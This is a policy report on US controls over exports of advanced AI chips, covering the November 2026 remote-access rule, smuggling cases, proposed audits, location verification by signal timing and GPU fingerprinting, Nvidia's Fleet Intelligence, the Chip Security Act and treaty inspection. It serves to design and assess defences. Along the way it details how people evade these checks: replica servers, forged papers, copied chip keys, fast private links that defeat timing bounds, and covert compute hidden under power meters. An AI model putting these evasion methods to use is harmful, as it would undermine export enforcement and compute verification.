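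In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI diffusion rule, which would have required a licence for advanced chips going anywhere in the world. Mondaq's *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence "Diffusion" Rulemaking* (2025) lists exceptions for 18 allies and partners and for small orders. A single customer could have received up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or about 1,700 H100s, without a licence. In May 2025, the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the rule.

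The announcement left companies unsure which of the older controls still applied. According to *US takes step to halt Nvidia AI chip shipments to Chinese firms*, a Reuters report in The Standard, it created an opening for overseas subsidiaries of Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's Blackwell chips without a licence. In May 2026, BIS issued guidance that these subsidiaries did need a licence, and it told Quartz (2026) that the requirement had been in place since 2023. The Next Web's *US moves to close the loophole* cites an unnamed industry source's estimate that hundreds of thousands of advanced chips may have reached Chinese-linked companies abroad in the meantime. The guidance did not require data centres to stop using those chips.

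### The November 2026 rule

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November. It formally repeals the diffusion rule, narrows the ways foundries can treat a customer's chip as unrestricted, and adds two controls aimed at chips that have left the United States.

One control requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, or to transfer them within those countries, because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unusually high. The four Asian countries had become some of the largest importers of American AI chips. Companies with American headquarters or an American ultimate parent are exempt, so Google can equip a data centre in Malaysia without a licence, but a Malaysian competitor needs one. In exchange for the exemption, the exporter has to file monthly reports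 that include the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, the quantity and the TPP (National Law Review, 2026).

The other control applies worldwide. It requires a licence for chips if the seller knows that they are going to a data centre that provides more than 12 million "aggregate TPP" to companies from China, Macau or about 20 other places under American arms embargoes, such as Russia and Iran. Aggregate TPP is the TPP of each chip added up over all the chips. An H100 has a TPP of 15,832, according to a separate analysis in the National Law Review (2026), and

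12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758

A data centre therefore crosses the limit with its 758th H100. With Nvidia's newer B200, it crosses the limit at 334 chips, which fit in five standard 72-chip racks. The 32 racks that the Shanghai start-up INF Tech rents in Indonesia total about 83 million TPP if they hold B200s, nearly seven times the limit. Under the new rule, data centres that were already providing computing power above the limit need a licence within 90 days, by 17 February 2027, to continue.

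The limit is low, since 757 H100s running at full speed would need more than four years to perform 10^26 operations. They would draw about three-quarters of a megawatt, whereas in May 2025 BIS had issued guidance telling exporters to look closely at data centres above 10 megawatts. A low limit makes it harder to assemble a large cluster out of small rentals, and the rule also counts data centres as one if they are "linked" by networks that let them work together. But a Chinese company could rent just under the limit from each of 16 unconnected data centres and have more than the 11,600 H100s needed to perform 10^26 operations in 100 days. It could hardly use them for a single training run without linking them, but it could use them to run finished models, since each site can serve its own users.

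BIS regulates use because a chip can be rented to a new customer without moving. Suppose a company in Thailand gets a licence for 1,000 H100s to serve local banks, and a year later rents them all to a developer in Beijing. Under the new rule, the change of customer requires a licence. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) points out that this applies even to a holder who had no part in the original export. A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026) adds that the rule covers indirect access, such as when a non-Chinese company rents the chips to train a model for a Chinese one.

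The rule has two notable exceptions. Data centres may provide any amount of computing for systems that only recommend products or content, if the exporter reports this to BIS. The same chips can also train a language model, so someone has to check that they don't. The rule also does not cover data centres inside the United States, because nobody has exported those chips, so a Chinese company can still rent them.

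BIS also asserts that much of this was already illegal. According to Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), the agency now reads its 2023 rule as covering any foreign data centre where companies from embargoed countries used more than half of the computing power, and it urges violators to report themselves. BIS had earlier advised that its rules did not cover providing computing capacity, because the provider ships nothing to the user. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) notes that BIS had also lobbied for a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed new legislation. The bill has passed the House but not the Senate.

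Its new interpretation of the old rule could make the new rule harder to enforce, because a data centre that answers its supplier's questions honestly may be admitting to three years of violations.

### What the cases prove

Operation Gatekeeper is the best-established smuggling case. The Justice Department announced in December 2025 that a Texas company, Hao Global, and its owner had pleaded guilty. Between October 2024 and May 2025, they had exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of H100s and H200s, using false paperwork about the goods and their destination. At $30,000 a chip, that is a little over 5,000 chips. Prosecutors charged two other men at the same time, but those charges are only allegations.

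Prosecutors also allege, in an indictment, that three men affiliated with the server builder Super Micro, including an executive, conspired to smuggle chips to China. As Avellar and Grunewald describe the indictment, the men used non-working replicas to stand in for servers that had already left. The nuclear equivalent is a dummy fuel assembly. If this account is true, an inspector who checked only the number of servers and their labels would not have discovered that the real ones were gone.

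The evidence against Megaspeed is harder to judge. The Singapore company rents Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres to Chinese customers, and American officials suspect it of also diverting chips to China. According to a joint statement by the Department of Commerce and Department of Justice (2026), the Commerce Department opened an investigation in 2024 and asked Nvidia for sales records in May 2025. In June, Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list, and BIS agents inspected the company with Singaporean police. The Justice Department then took over the criminal investigation, but the statement, dated 16 November 2026, announced no charges.

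A week later BIS added Megaspeed and six related companies to its Entity List (Revell 2026, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*). Companies on the list need a licence for American technology, which BIS normally refuses. The agency cited a significant risk of diversion, a much lower standard than proof, and Megaspeed denies wrongdoing (Pereira 2026, *Megaspeed hit with US trade ban*).

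Chris McGuire, a former White House official, argued that Megaspeed's listing would have little effect because BIS left out a designation that would have extended it to more foreign-made goods, and Nvidia's chips are made in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *US blacklists Megaspeed, but leaves potential loophole for lower-performance chips* says, however, that a separate rule already covers advanced chips wherever they are made. That seems right for the most important chips.

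Nobody knows how many chips smugglers have moved. In a 2025 paper for the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, Erich Grunewald and Tim Fist estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Court cases give a rough check on the low end. The joint statement counts 17 defendants in six investigations who are charged with smuggling billions of dollars' worth of semiconductors. At $30,000 per chip, $2 billion buys about 65,000 chips, so if the charges hold up, smugglers have moved at least tens of thousands of chips over the past few years.

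The upper end of the estimate roughly equals the number of chips that may have reached Chinese companies abroad while the rules were unclear. Those purchases needed no false papers. Counts of "diverted" chips can therefore differ widely depending on whether they include sales the buyer thought were lawful.

Nvidia long played the problem down. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that there was no evidence of AI chip diversion, and pointed out that a Blackwell rack weighs nearly two tons. The company has also argued that building data centres from smuggled parts makes no economic sense, because it services only authorised products. But according to PBS News, Huang testified at a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026 that he now believed smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips, though he maintained that Nvidia had complied with the rules.

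### Why officials lose track of chips

Resale is the oldest reason export controls lose track of chips. A seller's liability depends on "knowledge" of a violation, which includes awareness that one is highly probable. This test gives a firm good reason to stop a suspicious sale, but not to keep asking about chips it has already sold.

The November rule tries to fix this by requiring sellers to obtain the data centre's own records of customer screening, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre refuses, the rule presumes that the seller knows of a violation unless the seller can resolve the doubt before shipping. This stops sellers from remaining deliberately ignorant at the time of sale, though it does less about data centres that provide complete but false records.

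The rules also leave most of the checking to sellers and data centres, which make money from the customers they are meant to check. Nvidia told data-centre operators in early November that 51% of their business must come from non-Chinese companies, according to Tom's Hardware's *New US rules aim to close loophole, restrict Chinese firms’ remote access*, but it is unclear how well that has worked.

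The January 2026 rule that opened the way for H200 sales to China relies on the Chinese importer to vet its own customers and to keep prohibited organisations from using the chips remotely, according to Morgan Lewis' *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The rule also requires independent testing, but this takes place in the United States before the chips leave, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Revises License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026).

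BIS can't do much of the checking itself. Its budget was about $191 million in fiscal 2025, and Fist and Grunewald reported in 2023 that it had only one export control officer for Southeast Asia and Australasia. The administration has asked for $450 million for fiscal 2027, but Avellar and Grunewald expect that even this would be too little.

More inspectors would not have solved every problem in the Megaspeed case, because BIS had already visited the company 17 months before the listing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the Commerce Department had been late to restrict the company, and President Trump suggested that the commerce secretary may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China, according to ETV Bharat's *Trump Administration Moves To Block China From Indirect Access* (2026). Senator Maria Cantwell, a Democrat, accused the department of delaying despite repeated warnings,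 according to MeriTalk's *Commerce, Justice Detail Megaspeed Probe; AI Chip Controls Tighten*.

Diplomacy has also delayed a rule that would automatically extend Entity List restrictions to affiliates of listed companies. The government suspended it in November 2025 during a trade truce with China, and the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) prolongs the suspension until 10 January 2027. Until then, a listed company can set up a new subsidiary faster than the bureau can list it.

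### Private auditors and other remedies

Avellar and Grunewald look for checks that the United States could put in place within about a year. They rate how well each one would detect a violation by state-linked buyers, by companies using intermediaries, or by brokers who exist to resell chips. The ratings are their own judgement rather than test results. They discuss cost but give no figures.

| Check | Effectiveness | Cost | Main weakness |
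|---|---|---|---|
| Tracing export documents | Low | Lower if software reads the documents | Forged papers |
| On-site inspection | High | High, so best kept for risky exports | Replicas |
| Inspection by fixed video cameras | Medium | Lower than a visit | Synthetic video |
| Video tour directed by an auditor | Medium | Lower than a visit | Staging |
| Recalling random chips | High | Saves travel, but embassies need storage and trained staff | Swapped serial numbers |
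| Measuring signal delay | High | Relatively low: under $1 million for firmware, then $2.5–12.5 million a year for servers | Does not work before installation |
| Stricter customer screening | Medium | High unless automated | Hidden ownership |
| Audits of customer screening | Medium | Not estimated | Exporters may not report large customers |
| Comparing declared use with the customer's business | Low | Limited if it covers only large customers | Front companies |
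| Audits of rented computing power | Medium | Not estimated | Customers can use several providers |

The high rating for on-site inspection assumes that inspections will be better than many past ones. Avellar and Grunewald want inspectors to verify the identity of the staff who meet them and check that the equipment runs. They also suggest having a sample of working chips prove their identity cryptographically, which a replica could not do.

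Random recall is the most original proposal. BIS would pick serial numbers and give the owner 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. If a buyer has diverted a share *f* of its chips and BIS asks for *n* of them, the chance that at least one is missing is approximately

1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*

If BIS recalled ten chips from a buyer that had diverted a fifth of its stock, there is an 89% chance that the buyer would be unable to produce them all. If the buyer had diverted only 5%, BIS would need to recall 45 chips to have a 90% chance of catching it. The burden on honest owners looks small, since staff at one American computing centre with 1,056 GPUs already replaced about 0.45% of them each year because of faults. But BIS would need a registry of who owns each chip, which it does not have, and a recall would not reveal who was using a chip the day before.

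Measuring signal delay would be a cheaper way to check chips' locations repeatedly. The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, would require some form of location check, and Nvidia is developing software for one.

The November rule makes audits of rented computing power more useful than they were when Avellar and Grunewald wrote, because cloud access was not directly regulated then. It also makes the audits simpler. Avellar and Grunewald proposed calculating each customer's total operations, which requires estimating how heavily the chips were used. The new rule limits capacity, so an auditor can compare the limit with the number and type of chips the provider allocated, but finding out whom the customer works for is harder.

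BIS does not have the staff for most of these checks, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that it accredit private auditors. No such scheme exists for chip exports yet. Auditors could inspect data centres, direct video tours and review customer screening, using standard forms that BIS could compare with its export records. This would address the failure of the 1990s supercomputer security plans, under which American inspectors could visit at short notice but never did.

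Auditors would have a conflict of interest if exporters or data centres chose and paid them, since a strict auditor might lose clients. BIS could instead assign auditors itself, repeat a sample of their inspections and withdraw accreditation from those who missed problems. It would then supervise perhaps a few dozen audit firms rather than thousands of chip buyers, which is more realistic for an agency of its size.

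### Checking without the host's help

Private auditors have no more right than BIS to enter a data centre in another country. Access is usually arranged by contract. A supplier can make it a condition of sale, or BIS can make it a condition of the licence, and a buyer who refuses gets no more chips. This can work where the local government does not object and the buyer expects to order again. The threat of losing future supply does not deter a broker who plans to disappear after one large order.

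Singapore's police helped with the visit to Megaspeed. For less willing governments, the November rule relies on pressure. When BIS decides on licences for the five countries, it will consider how effective their own export controls are and how well they cooperate with American enforcement. The rule also warns that countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or new licence requirements. Malaysia has introduced chip export rules of its own. This pressure works on governments that want American chips, but it gives them a reason to show results, not necessarily to reveal everything they find.

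Most diverted chips are believed to end up in China, where the United States lacks consent for checks and has little left to withhold as leverage. It can prosecute smugglers within reach of American courts, as in Texas, and cut off their suppliers. Both measures make smuggling more expensive, which is all Avellar and Grunewald ask of a check, but neither shows how many chips have already arrived. The 2024 estimate ranges from 10,000 to several hundred thousand, and American officials cannot narrow it by counting the chips.

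## Can a chip show where it is without a visit?

A chip that is running and connected to the internet can provide good evidence of roughly where it is. Location verification measures how long the chip takes to reply to a server at a known place. Nvidia already offers software that does this, and Congress is close to passing a law that could make such a check a condition of export. The check can reveal that a chip has gone missing from a data centre in Malaysia, but not that a company in Beijing is using a chip that is still there. Nvidia's current system also relies on the company's keys and servers, so a rival government would have little reason to believe the results.

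### Timing a reply

Satellite navigation does not work well for locating chips because GPS signals are too weak to get through data centre walls and are easy to fake, according to Transformer's *Chip location verification is the new export control battleground*. The delay method uses the chip's network connection instead.

1. A "landmark" server at a known place sends the chip a random number, which nobody could have predicted.
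2. The chip signs the number with a secret key stored inside it and returns the signature.
3. The server checks the signature, which shows which chip replied.
4. The server notes how long the reply took.

The random number prevents the owner from preparing an answer in advance or replaying an old one. The time gives a maximum distance. Suppose the chip is at distance *d*, the signal travels at speed *v* and the chip takes time *p* to sign. On a perfectly straight cable, the round trip takes

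*t* = 2*d*/*v* + *p*

Real cables bend and network equipment adds delays, so the chip may be closer than this equation implies. It cannot be farther away than

*d* ≤ *v* × *t* / 2

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200 km per millisecond. If a server receives a chip's reply 5 milliseconds after sending it a message, the chip is within 200 × 5 / 2 = 500 km of the server.

An owner can easily make a chip look farther away by delaying the reply, but this only makes the chip look more suspicious. To make it look nearer, the owner would have to send the signal faster than the verifier thought possible. Avellar and Grunewald warn that fast private connections can do this. Such connections work against a verifier who assumes that signals move at the usual speed of the public internet, which is well below the physical limit. Radio signals travel through air at nearly 300 km per millisecond,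 which is faster than light in fibre. A verifier who wants a bound that no technology can beat should use 300 km per millisecond, which raises the 500 km in the example to 750 km.

The bound's usefulness depends on geography. Kuala Lumpur is more than 1,800 km from Hainan and the Chinese mainland, so any reply to a server there within 12 milliseconds rules both out. Hanoi is less than 150 km from the Chinese border, so a server there would need a reply within about one millisecond to do the same. The time the chip takes to sign its reply also matters, since 10 milliseconds of signing adds 1,000 km to the bound in fibre. The verifier can subtract that time only if nobody can make the chip sign faster.

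Several servers can narrow the area, because the chip must be inside the circle around each one. Researchers at IAPS estimated that a worldwide network would need 100 to 500 servers, according to Transformer. Avellar and Grunewald recommend placing the servers densely near countries where the risk of diversion is high.

### Keys, servers and silence

If someone copies a chip's secret key, a decoy can answer from the permitted data centre while the real chip works elsewhere. Tee and Happel (2026) point out in *GPU Fingerprinting for Location Verification* that Nvidia did not design its key protection to withstand advanced attacks by people with physical access to the chip. But each chip has its own key, so a smuggler would have to repeat the attack for every chip. That would deter many brokers, but it might not stop a government with a good laboratory and a strong motive.

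The operators of the landmark servers also have to be honest, because anyone who controls a server can falsify its timings. It helps to compare timings from servers run by different organisations.

A chip can respond to a location check only if it is switched on and connected. Smugglers usually divert chips in transit, according to Transformer, and a chip in a crate can't respond. A smuggler who has got a chip into China has no reason to let it respond from there either. The usual sign of diversion would therefore be a missing response, which a verifier can notice only with a list of the chips that should be responding and the date each should have started.

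Chips also go silent for legitimate reasons, because owners keep spares, send faulty chips for repair and disconnect some machines for security. Suppose 1% of a company's 10,000 chips are silent on a given day for these reasons. An inspector would have 100 chips to ask about, and a smuggler could hide 20 smuggled chips among them for a while. A rule would need to allow a grace period and then require a physical check of chips that stayed silent.

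### Tests on real chips

Researchers have built a rudimentary prototype of the delay method for Nvidia's H100. According to Transformer, the prototype used servers from Google's Cloud Run service, so a landmark network may not need much new equipment. Neither Transformer nor Avellar and Grunewald report how accurately it located the chips. Nvidia told Wccftech that it had demonstrated its own version privately before offering it to customers.

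Tee and Happel tested a way to identify chips without a stored key. Manufacturing leaves tiny differences even between GPUs of the same model. Their program makes the processing units inside a GPU race to add one to a shared counter, and each unit records the number it finds there. The order in which the units reach the counter varies from chip to chip. Over many rounds, the order forms a pattern that can serve as a fingerprint.

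A starting number, called a seed, determines which part of each unit joins the race and how long it waits first. A different seed produces a different fingerprint, so an owner cannot replay an old answer. Tee and Happel confirmed this on 8 GPUs with 16 seeds. To compare two fingerprints *x* and *y*, they add up the differences between the recorded numbers:

*D*(*x*, *y*) = Σ |*x*ᵢ − *y*ᵢ|

The main test used 24 H200s rented from a cloud provider. The program ran ten times on each chip with each of two seeds, for 480 runs in all. For each chip and seed, eight runs served as the registered record and two as later checks. The program matched each check to the closest registered fingerprint and identified the right chip 98.8% of the time, compared with about 4% for random guessing. When it used the better match from a pair of checks, it was right every time.

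With so few chips tested, a perfect score is statistically consistent with an error rate of up to 1.5%, which would mean thousands of mistakes in a fleet of a million. Tee and Happel expect larger fleets to need more fingerprints per chip. They have not yet established whether the fingerprints stay the same as chips age, heat up or travel.

The fingerprint is also too slow to measure distance well. Each run takes about 2.9 seconds, so an owner who found a way to run the program just 1% faster would save 29 milliseconds. A signal in fibre can travel 2,900 km and back in that time, so the owner could move the chip that much farther away without changing the total reply time. Tee and Happel recognise the general problem and say the program's running time must be consistent and hard to reduce. Their test shows that software can tell GPUs apart, but not yet that it can locate them without a key.

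Registration would take time too. A server can use each seed only once, so the manufacturer has to record enough fingerprints before the sale to last for the chip's whole life. For daily checks over four years, with eight registration runs per seed as in the test, that means

1,460 × 8 × 2.9 seconds ≈ 9.4 hours

per chip. Weekly checks would cut this to about 80 minutes. Chips already in use would have to register where they are, which requires some other proof that they are the right chips.

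### What Fleet Intelligence measures

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence is the first location check in large-scale commercial use. Nvidia announced it in December 2025 as a tool for data-centre operators and made it generally available, for free, in May 2026. According to a technical post by Nvidia, the customer installs a small program on each server. The program records power use, temperature, how busy the chips are, memory and network performance, and errors, and sends the readings to Nvidia's cloud service. It cannot change settings on the server, and its code is public, so customers can see what it collects.

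The service also checks that the chips are genuine. A chip measures its own firmware, the low-level software that controls it, and signs the result with a key. Nvidia compares the result with the values it expects and returns a pass or a fail, daily or on demand. This check, known as attestation, works on Nvidia's two newest generations, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, but not on Hopper. The smugglers in Operation Gatekeeper dealt in H100s and H200s, both Hopper chips. For those models, the service relies on readings from a server that the owner controls.

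Nvidia has published less about how its tool determines location. The tool uses server readings and communication delays, according to EconoTimes' *Nvidia Requires Emerging Overseas Cloud Providers to Track GPU Locations* (2026), and Nvidia told Wccftech that the tool indicates which country a chip is in. That is precise enough to distinguish a chip in Malaysia from one in China, but not to identify which warehouse it is in.

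On 30 November 2026 Nvidia said it would require "neoclouds" outside the United States to use the tool, so they can verify the identity and location of their chips in BIS audits. Neoclouds are newer companies whose main business is renting out AI chips in their own data centres. Fleet Intelligence covers more than 100,000 GPUs so far, less than 2% of the 5.9 million chips that Epoch AI expects Nvidia to make in 2026 alone. Nvidia also plans to keep visiting customers' sites to check delivered products.

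Nvidia did not give a start date or explain how auditors would confirm a location, according to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026). It also announced no penalties for customers who refuse, as TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached* notes, though Nvidia could stop selling to them.

The requirement is likely to work best on companies that want to keep buying. In *Nvidia To Use Fleet Intelligence Tool To Combat GPU Smuggling* (Martin, 2026), Richard Rudometkin, a sales executive at a server supplier with a hub in Malaysia, said his company would adopt the tool if it helped customers get approval for GPUs. But Grunewald told Transformer that smuggling usually involves a shell company or distributor that takes delivery, relabels the chips and disappears. Such a company is not a neocloud and would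 never install the software. The requirement would expose it only if Nvidia also tracked which chips it had sold but had never reported.

### The Chip Security Act

The Chip Security Act would extend some form of checking to every exporter of advanced AI chips. Senator Tom Cotton introduced it in May 2025, and Bill Huizenga, Bill Foster and others introduced a matching bill in the House. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it in March 2026. In June, Huizenga proposed adding it to the annual defence bill (*Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33*, 2026).

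The Act is not yet law. On 3 December 2026, Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, became the last leader to agree to include it in the final defence bill, Eastland reported the next day. Both chambers still have to pass the bill, and the president has to sign it. Eastland's sources said the Act had changed very little, so the June text is the best guide to what the final version will require.

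Despite its reputation as a chip-tracking bill, the Act does not insist on tracking. It tells the Commerce Department to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably verify whether a chip has gone to a forbidden destination. The options include

- periodic audits or inventories at the buyer's site;
- periodic statements by an American company, or another that the department trusts, that it still controls all its chips and can account for them;
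- location checks that time replies to a trusted landmark server.

The department can choose different mechanisms for different regions and companies. For example, it could let Google vouch for its own data centres abroad but demand timed replies from a new company in a high-risk country. The Act does not call for a kill switch, a "geofence" that stops a chip from working outside a set area, or location checks that need hardware changes. The department would therefore have to rely on keys already in the chips or on software such as Tee and Happel's.

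The deadlines in the June text run from the day the Act becomes law. The right-hand column shows when they would fall if the president signed it at the end of December 2026.

| Step | Deadline | Latest date |
|---|---|---|
| Report to Congress on possible mechanisms | 210 days | Late July 2027 |
| Draft regulations | 270 days | Late September 2027 |
| Final rule, with mechanisms required on exports | One year | End of 2027 |
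| First review of stronger mechanisms | Two years | End of 2028 |
| Requirement for stronger mechanisms, if the department wants one | Two years after that review | End of 2030 |

Rehman (2026) points out in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that the 2025 version allowed only 180 days for the first mechanisms. Rehman also objects that "periodic" audits need not be random or at short notice, so a dishonest owner could prepare for them.

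The text weakened again between March and June. The March version that Rehman quotes required the final rule to include a duty to tell BIS when a mechanism could not confirm that a chip was where it should be. The June version only allows the rule to include one. Since a missing reply is the most likely sign of diversion, without that duty BIS would depend on companies choosing to report their own missing chips.

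The requirement applies when someone exports a chip, re-exports it or transfers it within a foreign country, so a chip already abroad that stays with its owner would not need a mechanism. The department is allowed but not required to record the location and current user of every exported chip, which would give verifiers the list they need. After notifying Congress, it can waive the requirements if they unduly burden American competitiveness and enough foreign chips are on sale without similar checks. The waiver could matter if Huawei began to export in large numbers.

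### Is it feasible?

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed the bill in March 2026 and called its tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Foster, a Democrat, told MIT Technology Review in a November interview that Nvidia's representatives had reacted to the technical questions with "yeah, of course we can do this". Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) summarises the interview.

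Foster co-sponsored the bill and has nothing in writing from Nvidia, which did not respond to the magazine's request for comment. But Nvidia's conduct supports the account, since less than three weeks later it made its own location tool compulsory for some customers. Nvidia can almost certainly tell which country a connected chip is in, but this doesn't show whether smaller chip designers can do the same.

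The word "untested" is more accurate. A system that works for honest customers can still fail against a smuggler. Nvidia would not tell Reuters whether its tool could prevent smuggling. Tee and Happel say their method needs several rounds of "red-teaming", in which researchers attack a system to find its flaws. The Act's first-year deadline leaves time for some of that work if the Commerce Department picks a mechanism early.

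Industry groups also argued in 2025 that the bill could cost too much and miss its goals. The known costs are small compared with Nvidia's revenue. The commercial risk is harder to estimate, because some foreign buyers may distrust a chip that reports to an American company. According to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia announces expanded National Security and Export Controls Compliance programs*, Nvidia used to say that it did not install "secret tracking devices". Fleet Intelligence is consistent with that statement, because customers install it themselves and can read the code.

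### What a location leaves out

A successful check proves that something holding the chip's key was within a certain distance of the server at the time. If the key has not left the chip and everywhere within that distance is in permitted countries, the chip was in a permitted place. This gives an inspector most of the information needed to detect smuggling across a border.

A location check doesn't show who owns a chip. A company in Johor could sell its chips to another firm in the same city, and the reply times would hardly change. Nor does the check identify the user, so the chips that INF Tech rents in Indonesia would pass every time. According to Eastland, the AI Overwatch Act, another part of the defence package, has provisions on remote access, as does the November BIS rule.

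To try to fill this gap, Nvidia has asked cloud customers for assurances that restricted companies will not use their chips remotely, according to World Journal's *防走私 Nvidia加強AI晶片出口管控 靠這一招追蹤海外GPU流向*. Such an assurance is reliable only to the extent that the cloud company knows its own customers.

Location also doesn't show what a chip is computing. Fleet Intelligence records how busy each chip is, but a busy chip may be training a new model or answering questions with an old one. Telling these apart would require records of the work itself or a meter on the chip.

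### A seller's tool and a rival's trust

Nvidia controls nearly every part of its system. It designs the chip, issues the key, decides what counts as a correct measurement, runs the service that checks the signature, and operates the servers that time the reply. BIS can accept this arrangement because Nvidia is an American company that the agency can investigate and punish.

China could not rely on the same system to check US compliance with a treaty. Chinese inspectors would have to trust that Nvidia had not issued spare keys, which would let a decoy pose as a chip that was actually at an undeclared site. The Chinese government would also be reluctant to run Fleet Intelligence in its own data centres, because the software continuously reports to an American company how heavily the chips are used. Chinese authorities have already questioned whether Nvidia's chips contain backdoors.

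The timing part would be easier for two governments to share. The speed of light is the same for both, and each could place its own servers at agreed sites and use its own clocks. Proving which chip replied is harder. Tee and Happel propose fingerprints as a way to monitor chips internationally without depending on stored keys. Both governments could watch the factory record each fingerprint and keep their own copies.

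But the people who know most about a GPU's internal design are best placed to imitate one. Tee and Happel say that a proper security test would benefit greatly from Nvidia's confidential design knowledge, and the same knowledge would help an American cheater. They suggest using many different fingerprinting programs, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. Under a treaty, each side could write its own programs and keep some secret until it used them. Even the secret programs would have to run on every chip during registration to provide a baseline for later results, and the other side might see them then.

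## Could inspectors count the chips in a data centre and check their use?

Inspectors could use existing methods to count the chips in a data centre, and a few hundred random checks would usually reveal any discrepancy large enough to matter. Checking what the chips compute is much harder. Researchers have detected hidden training on a single chip by measuring its electric current, but most of the equipment needed to check a whole data centre does not exist yet.

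### From the inventory to the rack

Avellar and Grunewald propose a procedure for export inspections. An operator that declared 20,000 chips in one building would first send an inventory with serial numbers, a map of the racks, shipping and receiving logs, and the names and credentials of the staff meeting the inspectors. The names matter because one of the men charged in the Super Micro case allegedly posed as an assistant from the facility's local law firm during an inspection.

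The inspectors then pick serial numbers at random, go to those racks, read the numbers and check the labels for tampering. A label that looks genuine proves little, since the replica servers in the Super Micro case allegedly had manufacturer labels and serial-number stickers too. Avellar and Grunewald therefore treat serial numbers as a first screen and attestation by a working chip as confirmation. A cheaper chip with a stolen key could still pass attestation, so inspectors would also want to time the chip on a short calculation.

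The formula for random recalls also works for on-site checks. If 5% of the declared chips are missing (1,000 of the 20,000), 60 random checks find at least one gap with probability

1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 95%

The number of checks needed depends on the share of chips missing and hardly at all on the size of the site. If 5% of the chips at a 200,000-chip site were missing, 60 random checks would give inspectors a 95% chance of finding a gap. But that 5% is 10,000 chips, almost enough for a 100-day training run of 10^26 operations. A treaty would do better to base the number of checks on how many missing chips would matter. That training run would need 11,600 H100s, or 1.16% of a national stock of one million. Inspectors would need about 260 checks, spread at random across the whole country, for a 95% chance of finding a gap of that size.

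These figures assume that every check on a missing chip exposes it. If inspectors mistake replicas for real chips half the time, 60 checks have only a 78% chance of finding a 5% gap, so attestation is worth the time even if it means checking fewer chips.

### Between visits

An operator could also truck chips from one site to another ahead of the inspectors. To prevent this, inspectors can seal racks after checking them, or watch the doors. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes joint monitoring of the "portals" through which equipment enters and leaves, with cameras inside the halls to show whether anyone removes, adds or modifies chips. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to similar monitoring of missile plants in the START treaty. Seals are less practical in a data centre than on a nuclear container, because technicians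 have to open racks for repairs, so inspectors would rely more on cameras. Avellar and Grunewald suggest placing each camera within view of another, so that if anyone tampers with one, the other records it.

Inspectors could count the chips in a data centre and check their use without new technology. The *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's report for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute says inspectors could start almost immediately if governments let them in. Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare use on-site inspectors, while far fewer include rerunning a developer's work to check it. One draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would replace return visits with continuous on-site verification. It cites American slaughterhouses, which may not operate unless government inspectors are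 present.

Chips, like nuclear fuel assemblies, can be counted as whole items, which is easier than measuring nuclear powder or gas. Unlike a fuel assembly, a chip can also prove its identity. But inspectors learn less from counting chips, because a chip can be used for a forbidden training run without leaving its rack, whereas plutonium cannot be used in a bomb while it stays under seal.

### What a power meter can show

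Every operation on a chip uses energy, but the amount varies with the number format, the values the chip multiplies, its voltage and where it keeps its data. The operator controls all of these, and a meter on the power supply shows none of them, so its readings can't establish exactly how much the chip has computed. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?*, worked out how much hidden work such a meter could miss.

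A dishonest operator can therefore run the declared work as cheaply as possible and spend the energy saved on hidden work. The hidden work must also fit into the time that the declared work leaves free. As a share of what the chip could do at full speed, the most it can hide is the smaller of

[*h*(*r*₁ − *r*₀) + *e*] / *c*  and  *g*(1 − *h*)

Here *h* is the share of the chip's capacity that the declared work uses. The declared work plausibly uses between *r*₀ and *r*₁ of energy per operation, and hidden work uses at least *c*. The uncertainty about energy for fans and idling, per operation of capacity, is *e*, and *g* is how many times faster the hidden work's number format runs than the declared one. If declared 16-bit work fills half the chip's time, and hidden 8-bit work runs twice as fast, the second expression is 2 × ½ = 1. The operator could then have done as many hidden operations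 as the chip could perform at full capacity in the 16-bit format.

Kimpson and colleagues found that power readings alone could miss hidden work worth up to 116% of capacity on Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip. That is a cautious upper limit, but a schedule designed to match the expected energy use did hide at least 41%. The limit fell to 5.9% with the tightest restrictions they considered, including the ability to rerun the declared work under the same conditions. If that figure held for a site with 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide the work of 5,900 chips, enough for 10^26 operations in about 200 days.

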